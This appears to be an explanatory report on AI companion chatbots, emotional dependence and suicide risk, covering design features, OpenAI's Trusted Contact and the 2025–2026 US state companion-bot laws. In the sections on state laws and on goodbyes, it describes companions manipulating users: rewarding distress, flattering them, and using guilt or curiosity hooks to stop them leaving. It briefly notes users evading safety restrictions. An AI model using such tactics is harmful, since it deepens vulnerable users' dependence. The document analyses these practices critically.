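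Regular check-ins also give users attention that doesn't depend on being in crisis. Trials of postcards and scheduled phone calls after suicide attempts had mixed results, but none found that this contact made people more suicidal. An app's check-ins could backfire if they made users feel they owed a reply, as notifications from some companion apps do. A message like "Hope the week went all right, no need to answer" is closer to a postcard because it puts less pressure on the user to reply.

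Oregon has unintentionally given developers a reason to avoid unprompted check-ins. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) defines an AI companion as a system that remembers the user, keeps up a dialogue about personal matters, and asks unprompted questions about emotional topics. An app must do all three to meet the definition, so one that only answers what Colin writes would seem to fall outside the law, however much he depends on it.

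Fading means doing less for users as their skills grow. At first, the AI might suggest the breathing exercise to Colin. A few weeks later, it might ask him to choose a skill, and later still it might just ask him the next day how the night went. Chapman did something similar with the client who rang him too often, and Pirkis and colleagues proposed it for frequent callers to helplines. Nobody seems to have tested fading with a chatbot.

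If Colin loses the AI's company whenever he reports coping well and gets it back when he has a bad week, the AI would be rewarding distress, against its designers' intentions. It would be safer to gradually reduce the help with coping on dates Colin has agreed to, slow down if he is struggling, and let him chat freely about his tomatoes throughout.

### Bringing in someone the user knows

Several of these features keep Colin talking to the AI, but a link to someone he trusts might get him talking to a person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults, launched in May, that provides such a link. A user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to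 reach out to the contact first and suggests ways to start the conversation.

A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, ideally within an hour. If they also see a serious concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way and asking them to check in. The message contains no details of the chat. The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

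This feature should strengthen the habit of asking a person for help, especially if the warning leads the user to make the call. But the contact isn't alerted on an ordinary bad day, so the feature makes a friend's attention depend more on a crisis. OpenAI could reduce this effect by suggesting that users also contact the same friend on ordinary evenings. The feature also can't help people with nobody to nominate, as was the case for many frequent callers to Lifeline.

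OpenAI's announcement has no figures for how many people have nominated a contact, how often reviewers send alerts or what happens afterwards. OpenAI also says ChatGPT may suggest a break after extended use and encourage people to contact crisis lines, professionals or people they trust, but it gives no results for these features either. The design is thoughtful, particularly the human review, but the announcement doesn't show whether it reduces crises or emotional dependence.

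OpenAI can already alert parents when a teenager whose account is linked to theirs shows signs of acute distress. Lecher reports that SB 1119 will require companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. An alert could save the life of a teenager whose parents were unaware of the danger. However, adults choose their trusted contact, while Maya may not want her parents to know. If an alert led to a furious row, she might learn to hide self-harm from both the AI and her parents. Telling her in advance what triggers an alert and what her parents will see would at least avoid an unpleasant surprise.

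### Deciding in advance

In psychiatry, an advance directive is a document stating how someone wants others to treat them in a crisis. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *The Agony of Opacity*, propose a version for chatbots. The app would ask users what behaviour might show that they were in crisis and what would help, such as a prompt to speak to a trusted person. To guard against emotional dependence, it would also ask how they usually socialise and who they are close to, so that the AI could suggest contacting those people when the user was struggling. The app would invite every user to create a directive, so that nobody felt singled out, but users could decline.

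Colin's directive might read like this:

> If I ask about my sister more than twice in one night, don't answer again. Remind me about the breathing exercise and tell me to ring my friend in the morning. If I say I want to die, ask me whether I'm safe, give me the crisis line and keep talking to me.

A directive could help because Colin might plan in the afternoon to wait for his friend, then turn to the AI at four in the morning. The directive gives his earlier plan more weight. It would also give the AI some of the information it needs to tell whether another answer would be coaching or reassurance. If the AI declined to answer, it would be following Colin's own rule, which should make the refusal easier to bear.

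Pendse and colleagues cite three studies in which people without that preparation felt shocked and rejected when a chatbot's safety mechanisms suddenly restricted a conversation, especially when they couldn't see why. In two of the studies, some users wrote prompts to get around the restrictions. Explaining a limit beforehand won't stop everyone from evading it, but people are less likely to feel rejected by a limit they helped to write.

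The difficult case is when Colin changes his mind at two in the morning and tells the AI to ignore the directive. If it agrees immediately, the directive achieves little. If it refuses, he may be stuck with instructions that no longer suit him. One solution is to make him wait until the next day to loosen the rule on reassurance, but let him ask for more help with safety at any time.

It is also hard to choose when to ask users for a crisis plan. All the participants in one of those studies first used a chatbot for something other than mental health support, and few people would fill in a crisis plan when signing up for help with programming. Pendse and colleagues suggest asking when someone starts to use the AI for emotional support. But people often start when they are very distressed, which is a bad time to write a plan for staying calm. The app could help first and ask for the plan the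 next day.

The proposal is untested, and Pendse and colleagues worry that extra steps could discourage people from seeking help. They recommend measuring whether new features increase users' sense of agency without making them less willing to use the support.

They also suggest that the AI regularly ask which kinds of support are helping, much as a psychiatrist does when adjusting a dose. This may work badly for reassurance seeking. Colin would probably say that the answers about his sister helped, because each one did for a few minutes. The AI should therefore ask him after the chat and again the following week.

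### What the laws require

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer those users to help. The table compares four of the laws.

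| Law | In force from | Reminders | Response to suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New York (2025)** | November 2025 | Not human: at the start and every three hours, for everyone | Refer the user to crisis services |
| **California SB 243** | January 2026 | Take a break, and not human: every three hours, for known minors | Refer the user to crisis services, and prevent suicide or self-harm content |
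| **Oregon SB 1546** | January 2027 | Take a break, and not human: every three hours, for known or suspected minors | Refer the user to the 988 line, and do more if the user continues to express such thoughts |
| **Washington HB 2225** | January 2027 | Not human: at the start and every three hours, or every hour for minors | Refer the user to crisis services, including for eating disorders |

The notice in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) doesn't have to suggest a break. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires that suggestion only for users the company knows to be minors, so neither law requires a company to suggest a break to Colin.

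The laws also differ in who can enforce them. In California, someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

Oregon's crisis rule is the most demanding of the four. It requires companies to use clinical best practice to decide what else the AI should do if someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Gluck notes that the law doesn't define this additional intervention. In operant terms, giving people more help when they keep expressing suicidal thoughts could reinforce that behaviour. But stopping after giving them a phone number would be worse for someone in real danger, and the extra help could be practical rather than especially tender.

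None of these crisis rules covers how the AI should reply on ordinary days. A company could follow them all and still have a chatbot that replies curtly when Colin talks about his garden and gives him far more warmth and attention when he is in crisis.

From July 2027, California's SB 243 requires companies to report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. This total can't show whether AI support reinforces crises. If referrals rose from 10,000 to 15,000, the company might have gained users or improved its detection, or the same people might be in crisis more often. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to track repeat referrals for each user. SB 243 limits the report to the information listed in the law, so data on repeat referrals would have to come from elsewhere.

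California and New York have gone further for minors this autumn. California's SB 1119 changes the section of SB 243 that contains the reminder and crisis rules (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). It requires time limits, parental alerts, safety plans and built-in mental health resources. Lecher reports that OpenAI supported it.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and bans a dozen chatbot features for users under 18. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that the ban covers flattery, encouraging secrecy, and suggesting that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child. Banning flattery should weaken the reward a teenager gets for whatever they have just done. But Gluck told the Associated Press that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A cautious company might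 make its everyday replies to teenagers less warm while keeping its crisis replies gentle, which would make a crisis more rewarding by comparison.

### The clause about unpredictable rewards

SB 243 originally went further than reminders. The July 2025 draft required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from rewarding users "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions" or encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), earlier versions of the clause protected only minors, before lawmakers extended it to everyone.

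The 4 September version of the bill, described in California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), no longer included the clause, independent audits or three-hour reminders for adults. The analysis doesn't explain why lawmakers removed the clause. Tech Oversight Project withdrew its support because of the September amendments, but the clause wasn't among its four main complaints, which concerned notifications, exemptions, audits and the delay before reporting began.

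The first half of the clause might have achieved less than its supporters hoped. The unpredictable part of using a chatbot is mostly the relief, which a company can't easily make regular. An AI that calmed Colin every time he used it would have complied with that half and might have taught him to rely on it even faster. The ban on encouraging more use was broader and probably more important, since it could have covered messages that stop people from leaving.

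Oregon has adopted a similar idea for minors. From January, companies must try to prevent companions from delivering a system of rewards or affirmations, "either on a variable schedule or otherwise", to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time a user spends with them. Including regular rewards closes the loophole in California's draft. But the wording might also cover a companion's praise when Maya uses a coping skill, since that praise is meant to reinforce behaviour. A court might well read the clause more narrowly, and Oregon exempts some software that supports patient care. Still, lawmakers need to specify which behaviour a company may not reinforce.

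Oregon also bans messages that respond to a minor's goodbye with simulated distress or attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy. The ban may not cover "There is one more thing to say", the tactic that kept people longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, because it works through curiosity. Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* is broader and requires reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that prolong a chatbot's emotional relationship with a minor. California's SB 243 has no comparable ban, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

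### When a companion changes or disappears

A company can suddenly end a user's relationship with a companion by closing the app, excluding a group of users or changing how the companion behaves. Replika users' posts became sadder after the company removed erotic role-play. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* cites research in which users experienced model changes, outages and even forgotten details as disruptions to a relationship.

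This could be extinction, grief or both. In extinction, users might write more often or more desperately for a while, then give up. In grief, the loss hurts even if they never try to write again. A replacement would help to tell these apart. Another chatbot that answered as fast should satisfy Colin if he only missed quick relief, but not if he missed a particular companion after a year of shared jokes.

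The Replika posts look more like grief than simple extinction, because users could still talk to the companion and get immediate replies. One person's panic attack when a site went down looks more like a reaction to losing a way to cope. Identifying extinction would require knowing how the users behaved over the following weeks, which neither example shows.

New York's ban may soon produce more cases. Suppose Maya lives there and her companion has called itself her best friend for a year. From New Year's Day, it will have to stop suggesting that they have a relationship. The app may still answer every message, but it will seem to Maya that her friend has changed its mind about her. The governor signed the bill only nine weeks before it takes effect, and LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies have little time to prepare. Connecticut's law bans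 offering minors a companion if certain harmful interactions are reasonably foreseeable, according to Tobey and colleagues. This could lead some companies to exclude minors altogether.

A hard cut-off has the advantage of immediately ending exposure to a dangerous product. If an AI companion encourages suicide, that should stop at once, not be phased out over six weeks. But the provider can often block the harmful replies immediately without removing the user's only source of companionship.

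For most other changes, gradual reduction seems safer. In the clinical data, extinction bursts were less common when therapists combined extinction with something else. Those patients weren't chatbot users, but their results are a reason to provide an alternative before removing the old reinforcer. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* reviews research on ending AI relationships that likewise recommends giving users notice, support during the transition and a way to keep their conversations.

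In early December, Maya's company could tell her the date and explain that the law is changing and she has done nothing wrong. It could let her save her chats, then make the companion a little less intimate each week while helping her plan time with people she likes. The steps should follow a fixed schedule, so that a crisis doesn't restore the old companion. If she became suicidal at any stage, she would need more human help.

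Gradual reduction also has risks. It gives a teenager several weeks to find a less careful app, and a drawn-out ending may hurt more than a quick one. No trial seems to have compared gradual reduction with a sudden cutoff for AI companions. Companies that have to change their products anyway could randomly assign users to a faster or slower change, provide safety support to everyone, and ask users a few months later how they are and whom they now talk to.
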